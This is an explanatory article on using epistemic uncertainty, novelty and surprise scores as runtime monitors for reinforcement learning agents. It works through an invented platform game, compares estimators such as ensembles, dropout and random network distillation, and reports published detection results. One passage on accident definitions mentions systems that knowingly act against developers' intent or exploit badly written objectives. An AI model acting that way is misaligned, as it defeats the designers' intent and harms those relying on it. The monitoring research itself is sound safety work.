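# Epistemic uncertainty as a runtime monitor of a reinforcement learning agent's surprise

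## What it means for an agent to be uncertain or surprised

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error: the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so as to collect more reward the next time. It outputs an action at every step, even in situations unlike any in its training, and the action alone doesn't show whether the situation is familiar. Engineers can add a second output that estimates how little the agent learned in training about its current situation, and record this estimate at every step. A sudden rise may mean the agent is about to fail. In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) say that a deployed agent should learn fast, keep its reward up in environments close to the training one, and flag unfamiliar states.

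In this field, uncertainty, novelty and surprise refer to different quantities, though the words are near-synonyms in ordinary speech. Some of these quantities can be calculated only after the event.

### A game-playing agent

In an invented example, an agent plays a platform game, and its only input is the picture on the screen, a grid of coloured pixels. At each step it receives one picture, its observation, and picks an action: run left, run right, jump or wait. The policy is the rule that turns the picture into an action, in this case a neural network. The agent gets one point for each gem and ten for the flag at the right-hand end of the level. An episode is one attempt, which starts at the left edge and ends at the flag, a pit or an enemy.

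Besides its policy, the agent has a value estimate, which predicts the total reward it will collect from the current state onward. With four gems and the flag still ahead, a good estimate is somewhat under 14, because the agent may die on the way and most training methods discount later rewards a little.

The training experience is the record of all the steps from which the agent learned. Here it consists of ten million steps on levels made of grass and stone, with no ice. Beetles patrol these levels. At a fork, a beetle goes up or down with equal chance, and it leaps without warning on one step in a hundred.

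A picture also leaves out the variables inside the game program, and if a graphics fault draws a pit as solid ground, the agent receives an image of solid ground.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

However much the agent practices, it cannot predict which branch a beetle will take at a fork. This uncertainty is aleatoric, which means it comes from chance in the environment. The agent also cannot predict how far it will slide on ice, but it could learn this from a few steps on ice. This uncertainty is epistemic, which means it comes from too little relevant experience. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but they could look up the word, whereas they have no way to find out how the coin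 will land. The paper further divides epistemic uncertainty into uncertainty about whether the chosen type of model can represent the truth and uncertainty about whether training has found the best model of that type. A network too small to tell ice from stone is an example of the first, and too few training levels would cause the second.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the agent's inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw two classes of points that overlap when the learner has one measurement of each point but separate cleanly when it has a second. Similarly, if a hidden counter in the game program decided the beetle's turns, they would be random to an agent that sees only pixels, but an agent with access to the counter could predict them perfectly. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that, in the philosophical sense, all uncertainty is epistemic.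 "Aleatoric" is best understood as chance relative to what this agent can observe.

An uncertainty estimate must also be about something specific. Charpentier and colleagues estimate uncertainty about the predicted reward, while other monitors estimate it for the next image or the choice of action. An agent may have little basis for predicting how a night-time level will look one step later but a good basis for predicting that the flag is still worth ten points. Whatever the uncertainty is about, Charpentier and colleagues require an epistemic estimate to fall as the agent trains longer in one environment and to be higher in very different environments.

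### Novelty

*Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) distinguishes novelty from surprise by how each is detected. Detecting novelty requires comparing an observation with memory, not making a prediction, while detecting surprise requires comparing an observation with an expectation. A leaping beetle is surprising even though the agent saw many leaps in training. A level with a black sky is novel, but its jumps are not surprising if they all land where the agent's model predicted.

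Searching memory for an exact match is of little use with images, because they rarely repeat exactly. Barto and colleagues borrow a distinction from the psychologist D. E. Berlyne between absolute novelty, a feature never seen before, and relative novelty, familiar features in a new arrangement. Almost every frame of a game has relative novelty. Practical novelty scores therefore measure how far an observation is from the training experience or, as in random network distillation, the error of a network trained on familiar images to predict another network's outputs.

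Many statisticians call an observation novel when its estimated probability is low, so novelty has the same formula as one of the measures of surprise below. A novelty score reflects how improbable a picture is among all the training pictures, whereas a surprise score reflects how improbable it is given the previous picture and action.

### Two measures of surprise

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 mathematical definitions of surprise and sorts them into four families. Two of them are enough to distinguish the cases that matter for a monitor.

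Shannon surprise is −log p(outcome), where p is the probability that the agent's model assigned to the outcome before it happened. With base-2 logarithms, surprise is measured in bits. An outcome with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and a certain outcome has 0 bits.

Bayesian surprise measures how far an outcome moves a belief. A belief is a probability distribution over possible descriptions θ of the world, such as the possible values of a coin's bias. Bayes' theorem turns the belief before the outcome, the prior, into the belief after it, the posterior, by raising the weight of each description that made the outcome likely. The distance between the two is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log [posterior(θ) / prior(θ)], which is zero when the belief has not moved. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*,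 take that average under the posterior. Modirshanechi and colleagues swap the prior and posterior, which can give a different value because the KL divergence is not symmetric. *Human Perception of Surprise* (2018) gives both forms.

In a program, "surprise" refers to a measured quantity, and neither formula implies that the agent feels anything. Even Barto and colleagues, who write about animals, set the emotion aside and consider only the conditions that elicit it.

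A model that predicts the next picture may output a single guess and no probabilities. The squared distance between the guess and the actual picture then serves as the surprise score. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that this error ranks outcomes exactly as Shannon surprise does, provided that the prediction is a Gaussian with a fixed and equal spread in every direction. They also cover a version that looks at reward alone, the absolute reward prediction error:

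|r + λV(next state) − Q(state, action)|

Here r is the reward just received, V is the value estimate of the new state, λ is the discount factor, and Q is the earlier estimate of the action's value. If Q was 8 and the agent falls into a pit, where it gets no reward now or later, the error is 8. An unfamiliar sky doesn't increase the error if it doesn't change the value estimates.

### Three coins

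If an agent is certain that a coin is fair and sees it land heads, the Shannon surprise is 1 bit because the outcome had probability 1/2, but the Bayesian surprise is zero because the agent had nothing to learn about the coin.

If a coin's bias is unknown and every chance of heads θ between 0 and 1 is equally credible, the average of θ is 1/2, so heads still carries 1 bit of Shannon surprise. This time, though, seeing heads changes the belief. The prior density is 1 everywhere, the posterior density is 2θ, and the predicted chance of heads on the next flip rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The Bayesian surprise is the integral of 2θ log₂(2θ) from 0 to 1, which is 1 − 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.28 bits. Swapping the prior and posterior in the calculation would give about 0.44 bits.

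The last coin has a 1% chance of landing tails. When it does, the Shannon surprise is −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits, but the Bayesian surprise is zero because the probability was already certain.

The total uncertainty before each flip, measured in the same units, is the entropy, or expected Shannon surprise. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) sets out the standard way to split it into two parts. The aleatoric part is the average entropy that would remain if θ were known. The epistemic part is the rest, which equals the mutual information between θ and the outcome.

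| Coin and outcome | Aleatoric, before | Epistemic, before | Shannon surprise, after | Bayesian surprise, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair beyond doubt, heads | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Unknown bias, heads | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| Tails 1% of the time, tails | 0.08 bits | 0 | 6.6 bits | 0 |

The number 0.28 appears twice because mutual information equals the average Bayesian surprise over the possible outcomes, and for this coin heads and tails are equally informative. On this measure, epistemic uncertainty is how much the agent can expect to learn from the next outcome.

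Bayesian surprise shrinks with experience. After 500 heads and 500 tails, another head still carries about 1 bit of Shannon surprise but only about 0.0007 bits of Bayesian surprise. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, consider this a defect because a belief based on so much data hardly responds to a rare but meaningful anomaly. They criticize Shannon surprise using the example of a uniform dartboard, where every landing point is improbable but nothing can be learned from any of them. Itti and Baldi similarly note that an outlier that is nearly impossible under both of two hypotheses does little to decide between them. These are good reasons to prefer the Bayesian measure for learning, but they are weaker for safety, because a beetle's leap can end the episode even though the agent learns nothing from it.

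### Which data would help

Each flip of the coin of unknown bias helps answer the question about that coin. Young constructs a case where the training data don't help. Every training sample comes from one place, where the labels are fair coin flips, but the question is about another place, where the label equals a hidden bit. The mutual information stays at one bit however many samples the learner collects, and drops to zero after a single observation of the other place. All of this uncertainty is therefore epistemic by the usual measure, even though the usual definition excludes it by covering only uncertainty that more training data removes.

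The ice in the platform game has this structure if experience on grass and stone doesn't help predict how slippery ice is. Ten million more steps on the old levels would then not reduce the agent's uncertainty about how far it will slide. Young also considers the case where a small fraction of the samples comes from the other place, and finds that n samples are essentially useless unless that fraction is at least about 1/n. For example, if one training step in ten million touched ice, a run of a million steps would most likely contain no ice.

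Young argues that reading "more data" as "more data of the right kind" gives up the definition as people use it, because whether an uncertainty is reducible then depends on the source of data. This seems right, and it matters in practice because developers often check an uncertainty estimate by watching it fall as the training set grows, which is no evidence about ice. Charpentier and colleagues test the first of their two requirements in the same way.

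### Before the outcome and after it

Suppose that at step 200 the agent stands at the edge of an ice field. Its epistemic uncertainty about the slide can already be high, because computing that uncertainty requires only the current image and the action being considered. The agent steps forward, and by luck the slide matches the model's best guess. The prediction error is close to zero, so the step would look uneventful in a record of errors alone, even though the agent did not know how it would slide.

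At step 350 a beetle leaps. A model that has learned the 1% rate of leaping correctly assigns this event 6.6 bits of Shannon surprise, even though it had no epistemic uncertainty about the beetle beforehand. An agent can therefore be surprised without having been epistemically uncertain. It can also be uncertain before anything surprising happens.

An agent can use its uncertainty while it can still choose another action. It can measure surprise only one step later, which is too late to avoid the event that caused it but often early enough to avoid the next one. For example, an agent that slides unexpectedly on one patch of ice has good reason to stop before it reaches another.

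### The parts of a runtime monitor

A runtime monitor is a program that runs beside the agent, computes a score at each step, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The score may be an uncertainty, a novelty or a surprise. Choosing the threshold is a separate problem. The fallback is what the system does after an alarm. For example, the platform game could pause and hand the controls to a person, and a car could brake. A trace is the plot of the score against the steps of one episode, and a spike is a short, sharp rise above the usual level at that point in the episode.

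Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, treat the response to an alert as part of the design, with a deployment plan that specifies the immediate action, an assessment of the alert's impact, and the steps to correct the cause. They use "out-of-distribution", the usual term for inputs from conditions unlike those of training, in a broad sense. For a traffic-sign reader in a car built for Europe, it covers a Chinese sign, which the car was not designed to handle, a rare European sign that the training images barely cover, and a sign that the training images contain but the model may not have learned because of how its developers set up the training. The model has seen few or no examples of the first two, so a score that tracks scarcity of experience has a fair chance of catching them, but it may well miss the third.

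### What counts as an accident

People usually install monitors to prevent accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that bad design can produce in real-world AI systems. It sorts the causes by where the design process went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective. The objective may be right but impractical to check often. Or the objective may be fine and the system still decides badly, because its training data were too few or poorly chosen or its model was too limited. The paper's example of this last failure is a cleaning robot that uses methods it learned in an office on a factory floor.

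Epistemic uncertainty is most directly relevant to that last group. Hüllermeier and Waegeman mention a self-driving car crash that killed the driver, the first such death in 130 million miles of testing. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) attributed the failure to extremely rare circumstances and saw it as a reason to pay attention to epistemic uncertainty.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the problems in the 2016 scheme with real cases to look for difficulties that the scheme misses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "accident" more narrowly than the 2016 scheme does, excluding misuse, in which people cause harm deliberately, and misalignment, in which a system knowingly acts against its developers' intent. Under the 2016 definition, harm from a system that knowingly exploits a badly written objective is still an accident if the designers did not intend the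 harm. This broader definition suits a runtime monitor better, because a score computed from pictures and predictions cannot distinguish harmful behaviour by what the system knew.

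## How uncertainty is computed at each step

An agent can compute some monitor scores before it sees the outcome and others only afterwards. In *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022) call the first kind of signal "plannable" and the second "retrospective". Estimates of epistemic uncertainty are plannable, and measures of surprise are retrospective.

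### Spread among value estimates

The most direct estimator replaces the agent's single value network with several. Developers start each network from different random weights and often give each one a different random sample of the agent's experience, which is called bootstrapping. All the networks learn to predict the same quantity. Where the training experience is dense, the data leave them little room to differ. Where there are no data, each network's output depends on its starting weights and its own sample, so the predictions tend to scatter. At each step the monitor runs the current picture through all K networks and takes the standard deviation of their outputs:

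spread = √[ (1/K) Σ (vₖ − v̄)² ]

Here vₖ is the estimate of network k and v̄ is the average of the estimates. Some agents estimate a separate value for each possible action, in which case the monitor uses the spread of the estimates for the action the agent chose.

Suppose the agent in the platform game has five value networks, and a new version of the game takes away five points for falling into a pit.

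| State | Five value estimates | Mean | Spread | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar grass | 8.1, 7.9, 8.0, 8.2, 7.8 | 8.0 | 0.14 | 8 |
| First sight of ice | 8, 3, 6, 9, 4 | 6.0 | 2.28 | unknown |
| Pit drawn as grass | 8.1, 7.9, 8.0, 8.2, 7.8 | 8.0 | 0.14 | −5 |

On grass the squared deviations from the mean add up to 0.10, which gives a variance of 0.02 and a spread of 0.14. On ice they add up to 26, so the variance is 5.2 and the spread is 2.28, about 16 times as large. In the last row a graphics fault has drawn a pit as solid ground. The networks receive the same picture as on grass and output the same five numbers. Their average is wrong by 13 points, but the spread is still 0.14 because it measures only how closely the networks agree.

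The amount of computation grows with the number of networks, both in training and at every step. A common way to reduce it is to build one network with shared early layers and K small output layers, called heads. This limits how much the heads can differ, since they all use the same internal features.

### Separating chance from inexperience

A network that outputs a single number gives no indication of how much the reward varies by chance. Developers can instead train each member to output a distribution, usually a Gaussian with mean μₖ and variance σₖ². The training loss is the negative log probability of the observed target y, which up to a constant is

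½ log σₖ² + (y − μₖ)² / (2σₖ²)

A small variance magnifies every error in the second term of the loss, and a large variance raises the first term. The loss is lowest when σₖ² matches the scatter of the targets around the prediction.

The total variance of the ensemble then splits into two parts:

total variance = (1/K) Σ σₖ² + (1/K) Σ (μₖ − μ̄)²

The average of the members' variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the variance of their means estimates epistemic uncertainty, and the sum of the two is the total. Suppose every member outputs a variance of 1 on grass and on ice, with the means given above. The total is then 1 + 0.02 = 1.02 on grass and 1 + 5.2 = 6.2 on ice. At a fork where a beetle may or may not block the way, the members' means might vary as little as on grass, but each member might output a variance of 9, for a total of 9.02. A monitor that used the total would rank the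 familiar fork above the unfamiliar ice. The epistemic part alone is 5.2 on the ice and 0.02 at the fork, so using it would rank the ice higher.

The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on how well the ensemble members have learned their variances. They have no data on how much outcomes vary on ice, so their estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is unreliable there.

### Randomized priors

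Ordinary training doesn't force the members apart where data are missing, and they may extrapolate in the same way. Ian Osband and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2018, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, set out in their own notation. Each member is the sum of a trainable network f and a second network p, whose random weights never change:

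g(x) = f(x) + p(x)

Training adjusts only f, to minimize the average of ‖f(x) + p(x) − y‖² plus a regularization term that keeps the weights from growing too large. Suppose that in a familiar state with a true value of 8, one member's fixed part outputs 2 and another's outputs −3. Their trainable parts learn to output 6 and 11, so both sums are 8. On ice, the fixed parts might output −1 and 4. If the trainable parts still output about 6 and 11, the sums are about 5 and 15, because the trainable parts haven't been trained to offset the fixed ones there.

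Osband and colleagues argue, by analogy with Bayesian linear regression, that such an ensemble approximates the Bayesian posterior. The fixed networks need no training, but they add computation at every step.

### Dropout sampling

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units on each pass, which reduces overfitting. Dropout sampling leaves the random switching on after training. The monitor runs the same picture through one network T times, with different units off each time, and takes the variance of the outputs:

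variance ≈ (1/T) Σ yₜ² − [(1/T) Σ yₜ]²

If five passes produced the estimates 8, 3, 6, 9 and 4, their variance would be 41.2 − 36 = 5.2, the same as for the ensemble. Developers train only one network, but the monitor may need dozens of passes per step.

The variance from dropout provably does not shrink towards zero as data accumulate, a flaw that Charpentier and colleagues cite from earlier work by Osband's group. With a fixed dropout rate, randomly switching off units adds noise however much the network has learned. Concrete dropout addresses this by learning a separate rate for each layer. Other variants change what the method switches off. DropConnect removes individual connections instead of whole units, and Masksembles uses a small, fixed set of masks whose overlap the developer can choose.

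### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) gives a novelty score without predicting rewards or future states. It uses two networks that each turn an observation x into a list of numbers. The target network f has random weights that never change. The predictor network f̂ learns to copy the target's outputs on the observations that the agent collects in training. The score is the remaining error:

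score(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The predictor learns to match the target's arbitrary outputs on familiar pictures, but it has not been trained to match them on others. Burda and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on many zeros mixed with varying numbers of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit a predictor was trained on, the lower its error on unseen ones. The score would be useless if the predictor learned to copy the target perfectly on every possible input, but ordinary gradient-based training did not produce such a predictor.

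The target always gives the same output for the same picture, so chance in the environment does not make the copying task unpredictable. Scarce data is still only one of four causes of prediction error that Burda and colleagues list. They also connect RND to ensembles with randomized priors. If such an ensemble has to predict zero everywhere, each member's trainable part must learn to cancel its fixed part, which is the same task as copying a random network. Each number in the RND output then corresponds to one ensemble member, and the squared error estimates the ensemble's variance if the ensemble has no systematic bias.

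RND needs one pass through each network per step. It reads only the current observation, so it gives the same score whether the agent is about to step onto the ice or wait at its edge. It is also sensitive to the scale of its inputs because the frozen target cannot adapt to them. Burda and colleagues therefore subtract a running mean from each input, divide by a running standard deviation and clip the result to between −5 and 5. Clipping makes a sensor reading 50 standard deviations from normal look the same to the monitor as one at 5.

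Burda and colleagues designed RND to reward agents for exploring, so their predictor keeps learning as the agent plays. A monitor should normally freeze the predictor after training. Otherwise, the predictor will learn any unfamiliar condition that lasts long enough, and the score will fall even though the policy is no better prepared.

### Disagreement and error in dynamics models

A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action. As with value networks, several such models form an ensemble, and the variance of their predicted means estimates epistemic uncertainty before the agent observes the next state. Afterward, the monitor can also compute the prediction error, which is a measure of surprise.

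Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, built a detector that supports both kinds of score. They let a trained policy run for 50 episodes in its normal environment and fitted five models to 90 percent of the data. Each model outputs a mean and a variance for every number in the next state. At run time the detector works as follows:

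1. It passes the current state and the chosen action to all five models.
2. It draws 200 possible next states from each model, 1,000 in total.
3. After the agent acts, it computes the mean squared difference between each of these samples and the actual next state.
4. It combines the 1,000 errors into one score. Taking the smallest error worked best, so a step counts as normal if even one sample came close.

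Haider and colleagues ran tests on four simulated control tasks, introducing a fault such as heavier body parts, altered actions or an outside force at a random moment in each episode. They used AUROC to compare several scores computed from the same five models. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

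| Score | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance of the samples, before the outcome | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Improbability of the outcome under the predicted distributions | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Error of the samples, after the outcome | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The scores that use the outcome did much better. Haider and colleagues suspect that in faulty conditions the models often make similar predictions that are wrong and overconfident, as in the pit example above. But the comparison does not isolate disagreement between the models, because the variance of all 1,000 samples is the total variance, which includes the aleatoric part.

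The choice of faults also favours the prediction error. The state in these tasks describes the robot's position and motion but not its mass or the forces on it. When an arm suddenly becomes heavier, the state and chosen action are the same on that step as they would have been without the fault, so any score computed from them is also the same. The score can change only later, if the fault pushes the robot into unusual positions. The prediction error can reveal the fault as soon as the arm moves less than expected. A score computed from the state and action would not have this disadvantage if the fault appeared in the observation itself, as an unfamiliar object in view would.

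The score in the middle row is closely related to Shannon surprise because it uses the probability density the models assigned to the outcome. It falls furthest behind the sampled error on HalfCheetah, whose state has 23 numbers, the most of the four tasks. Haider and colleagues explain that in many dimensions even normal outcomes have very low densities, so tiny prediction errors can distort the score.

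### Disagreement within one agent

Some agents already learn both a dynamics model and a value estimate. Filos and colleagues showed that such an agent can check the two against each other without training anything more. The value network V gives one estimate for the current state. For another, the agent uses its model to imagine k steps ahead, adds up the predicted rewards, and applies V to the imagined state at the end:

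vₖ = r₁ + λr₂ + … + λᵏ⁻¹rₖ + λᵏV(sₖ)

Here r₁ to rₖ are predicted rewards, sₖ is the predicted state, and λ is the discount factor. When k = 0, only the V term remains. The score is the standard deviation of v₀, v₁, …, vₙ for some n, and Filos and colleagues call it model-value inconsistency.

Suppose there is no discounting and V gives 8 on familiar grass. The model predicts a gem worth 1 point on the next step and no reward on the step after, and V is 7 in both imagined states. All three estimates are 8, so the score is 0. On ice, V may also give 8. But if the model predicts no reward, a state worth 5 after one step, and a pit worth 0 after two, the estimates are 8, 5 and 0, and the score is about 3.3.

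The score measures disagreement because a perfect model and a perfect value estimate would always agree, so if they disagree, at least one is wrong. The score can still be low when both are wrong, if they share the same mistake. Some methods make this more likely. For example, the Dreamer agent learns its value estimate only from episodes that its model generates, which pushes the two toward agreement.

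Because the score depends only on rewards and values, irrelevant details such as visual noise need not affect it. Filos and colleagues first tested it on a 5 × 5 grid after removing all training data about one corner. The score was higher in that corner than in visited cells, and with 20 imagined steps its pattern resembled that of a separately trained value ensemble. They then trained an agent called Muesli on five Procgen games, which generate new levels automatically. The score was low on training levels and higher on unseen ones. As the number of training levels grew, the score on unseen levels fell and the agent played them better.

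Another test compared the score with real ensembles in a walking task with sparse rewards, where an agent has to explore to succeed. In the hardest version, an agent that planned using the average of its value estimates earned 210 points out of 1,000. Adding a preference for high inconsistency raised this to 330, and adding a preference for the spread of a separate value ensemble raised it to 280. With three runs each and standard errors of 50 to 70 points, these results do not show that either signal is better, but they suggest that inconsistency, which takes less compute, carries similar information. Neither this test nor the one on unseen levels involved a fault during an episode, so both are indirect evidence about monitoring.

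The estimators differ in what they require before deployment and at each step:

| Estimator | What developers train | Computation per step | When the score is available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value ensemble | K value networks, or one with K heads | K passes, less with shared layers | Before the outcome |
| Value ensemble with randomized priors | The same, since the added networks stay fixed | The same plus the fixed networks | Before the outcome |
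| Dropout sampling | One network with dropout | T passes | Before the outcome |
| RND | One predictor network | One pass each through predictor and target | Before the outcome |
| Disagreement among dynamics models | Several dynamics models | One pass per model | Before the outcome |
| Prediction error | One or more dynamics models | One pass per model and a comparison | After the outcome |
| Model-value inconsistency | Nothing extra if the agent has a model and a value estimate | n imagined steps | Before the outcome |

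### Early tests of ensembles and dropout

The first tests of these estimators as detectors used small tasks and small networks, and researchers were still comparing detectors in 2026. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a 12 × 4 grid with a wall down the middle. The agent started at a random place in the left half and had to reach a random goal in the right half. It lost 1 point per step and gained 100 for reaching the goal. For the test, the agent started in the right half and the goal was in the left. They repeated the test throughout 10,000 training episodes, averaging over 30 runs each time.

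Sedlmeier and colleagues compared networks with ten bootstrap heads, with and without a randomized prior, against plain and concrete dropout with ten passes per step. With the bootstrap heads, uncertainty in the training environment fell over time and was always lower than in the mirrored environment. Adding the prior widened the gap. Neither dropout method separated the two environments reliably. Early in training, their uncertainty was sometimes higher in the mirrored environment, but later the order reversed. The researchers had expected plain dropout to fail because of its known flaw, but not concrete dropout, which can adjust its rate to the data.

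A follow-up paper, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020), changed the environment gradually. Each new version of the grid moved the range of starting columns one place to the right and the range of goal columns one place to the left, until the two ranges had completely swapped in the seventh version. The paper also moved the landing pad in LunarLander, a rocket-landing game. Its detector flagged a step if the uncertainty at that step was more than one standard deviation above the training average.

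The detector's score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of out-of-distribution steps that raise an alarm). On the first five versions of the grid, the bootstrap methods scored from 0.674 for the smallest change to 0.958 for the largest, and they reached 0.903 on LunarLander. Concrete dropout, with 40 or 80 passes, scored from 0.020 to 0.738 on the grid and from 0.280 to 0.484 on LunarLander.

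If half the steps are out-of-distribution, a detector that raises an alarm at every step has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and so an F1 of 0.667. The bootstrap result for the smallest change is hardly better than that. This is partly because the smallest change leaves four of the five starting columns and four of the five goal columns inside the training ranges, so about 64 percent of the episodes labeled new begin with a layout that could have occurred in training. The results for larger changes are more informative. With the bootstrap heads, higher uncertainty was also associated with lower reward across the versions, but concrete dropout showed no clear relationship.

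Dropout did better in some tasks. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, altered physical quantities such as gravity and pole length in two balancing tasks, CartPole and Pendulum, and corrupted the images in the video game Pong. They kept the altered versions in which the trained agent failed and ran each detector in several trials. Their headline AUROCs are the best of these trials, which makes the detectors look stronger than they usually were:

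| Task and change | Method | Best of five trials | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole, longer pole | Ensemble | 0.993 | 0.883 |
| CartPole, longer pole | DropConnect | 0.987 | 0.880 |
| CartPole, gravity 78.4 instead of 9.8 | DropConnect | 0.992 | 0.824 |
| CartPole, weaker push | Dropout | 0.780 | 0.712 |
| Pendulum, heavier pole | Dropout | 0.726 | 0.684 |
| Pendulum, shorter pole | Ensemble | 0.619 | about 0.60 |

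Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that ensembles work best overall and vary least between trials. But in CartPole with the longer pole, the ensemble and DropConnect had almost identical means, and in Pendulum the ensemble had the lowest best score of the three methods. In Pong, the ensemble was clearly better at detecting motion blur, with a best score of 0.910 against 0.707 for DropConnect, but DropConnect scored higher on moderate random noise, at 0.699 against 0.647.

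### Inputs far from the training data

Charpentier and colleagues found that ensembles were as unreliable as dropout. They added four uncertainty methods to a deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that estimates the value of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate. The tasks were CartPole, LunarLander and Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a jointed arm. In the main detection test, they replaced the whole state with random noise at every step and compared the resulting epistemic uncertainty with that of normal episodes.

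Dropout and ensembles detected the noise poorly, and their uncertainty in the training environment did not settle to a low level as training went on. Two methods that measure how far a state is from the training data did very well:

- Deep kernel learning turns the state into a short list of features and compares these with a set of learned reference points. Its uncertainty grows with the distance from these points, but it does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.
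- The evidential network, called PostNet, also extracts features and then estimates how common they were in training. This estimate, n, acts like a number of observations. The network averages its own prediction, with weight n, with a very uncertain default prediction that has a fixed weight.

Suppose the default is 0 with a weight of 1, and PostNet predicts 8. The result is 7.92 when n is 99 and about 0.08 when n is 0.01. When n is 0.01, the uncertainty is also close to that of the default. Both methods need only one pass per step. PostNet was the only one of the four whose epistemic uncertainty fell during training.

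Ensembles detected a mirrored grid but not pure noise. Charpentier and colleagues point out that a small ensemble is not guaranteed to produce a meaningful spread on extreme inputs. Pure noise is also far from the training data by construction, which suits methods that measure distance. In the mirrored grid, every object is familiar and only the arrangement is new. The two studies also used different networks and tasks, and neither ran the other's test, so the cause of the disagreement is not settled.

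Charpentier and colleagues also altered the states, the actions and the physics separately. Altered actions were the hardest to detect, and none of the four methods has a guarantee for them. The methods compute uncertainty from the state, which, as with the heavier robot arm, does not reflect a change made after the agent has chosen its action.

### Effects of the training algorithm

How well an ensemble works also depends on how the agent learns. *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Bykovets, Metz et al., 2022) studies PPO, a widely used algorithm that trains a policy on its own most recent episodes. PPO agents have both a policy and a value estimate, so the monitor can use how much the ensemble members differ on either. For the policy, the paper takes the standard deviation of each raw output across the members and averages over the outputs. It advises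 against using the entropy of the action probabilities, which can be high simply because two actions are equally good. On four Atari games, entropy had AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.53, no better than guessing.

Bykovets and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on four simulated robots and four Atari games. They then tested detection by changing the robots' physics and by showing the game agents levels they had never reached. The ensembles learned badly. In the game Seaquest they scored 123 points, compared with 3,899 for an ordinary PPO agent. The spread of their value estimates had an AUROC of 0.93 on one robot but 0.17 on another. On the second robot, the spread was usually higher on normal steps than on altered ones. They suggest that the ensemble members interfered with each other because they learned from shared data, while PPO needs each policy to learn from its own recent behaviour.

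Masksembles preserved more of the agent's performance than the ensemble did. On the simulated robot HalfCheetah, it earned 2,674 points, compared with 713 for the ensemble and 3,057 for the ordinary agent. The spread of its value estimates had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.88 across the eight tasks. Plain dropout had a higher AUROC on one of the games, Ms. Pac-Man (0.93 against 0.73), but its AUROC was 0.40 or lower on three of the four robots.

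## Unfamiliar states, rare mistakes and rendering faults in a trace

Burda and colleagues published an annotated trace of the RND score, the error in copying a fixed random network, for one episode of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player explores rooms full of enemies and traps and collects useful objects. In this episode the agent passes through 17 rooms, collects gems, keys, a sword and an amulet, opens two doors, and picks up a torch for the first time. The researchers numbered points on the trace up to 21 and matched most of the spikes to events on the screen:

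| Event | Numbered spikes |
| --- | --- |
| Narrow escape from an enemy | 3, 5, 6, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 |
| Lost life | 2, 8, 10, 21 |
| Difficult obstacle passed | 7, 9, 18 |
| Object picked up | 20, 21 |

The torch accounts for points 19 to 21 and for the largest spike. Burda and colleagues explain that the agent had never interacted with the torch before, whereas the smaller spikes mark fairly rare events that it had already experienced several times. An older kind of exploration bonus, suited to games with few possible states, counts the visits to each state and gives the agent 1/√n on visit n, so the bonus falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth. RND has no such counter, but its bonus was also smaller for narrow escapes because its predictor had been trained on earlier ones, and it had not been trained on any images of the agent handling a torch.

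Eight of the numbered spikes are narrow escapes and four are lost lives, so it would usually be wrong to read a spike as a failure. We can't tell from the annotations how many lost lives or escapes caused no spike, because the researchers started from the spikes and looked for events. They also chose this episode because of the torch.

The score in this trace was an exploration bonus recorded during training, so the agent was being rewarded for the novelty that the trace measures, and the predictor was still learning. If the training data contained no torches, the score from a deployed monitor with a frozen predictor would spike similarly every time the agent met one.

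### States with no similar training data

The torch is an example of an unfamiliar state. The first sight of ice in the platform game usually has the same effect, because no training picture resembles it.

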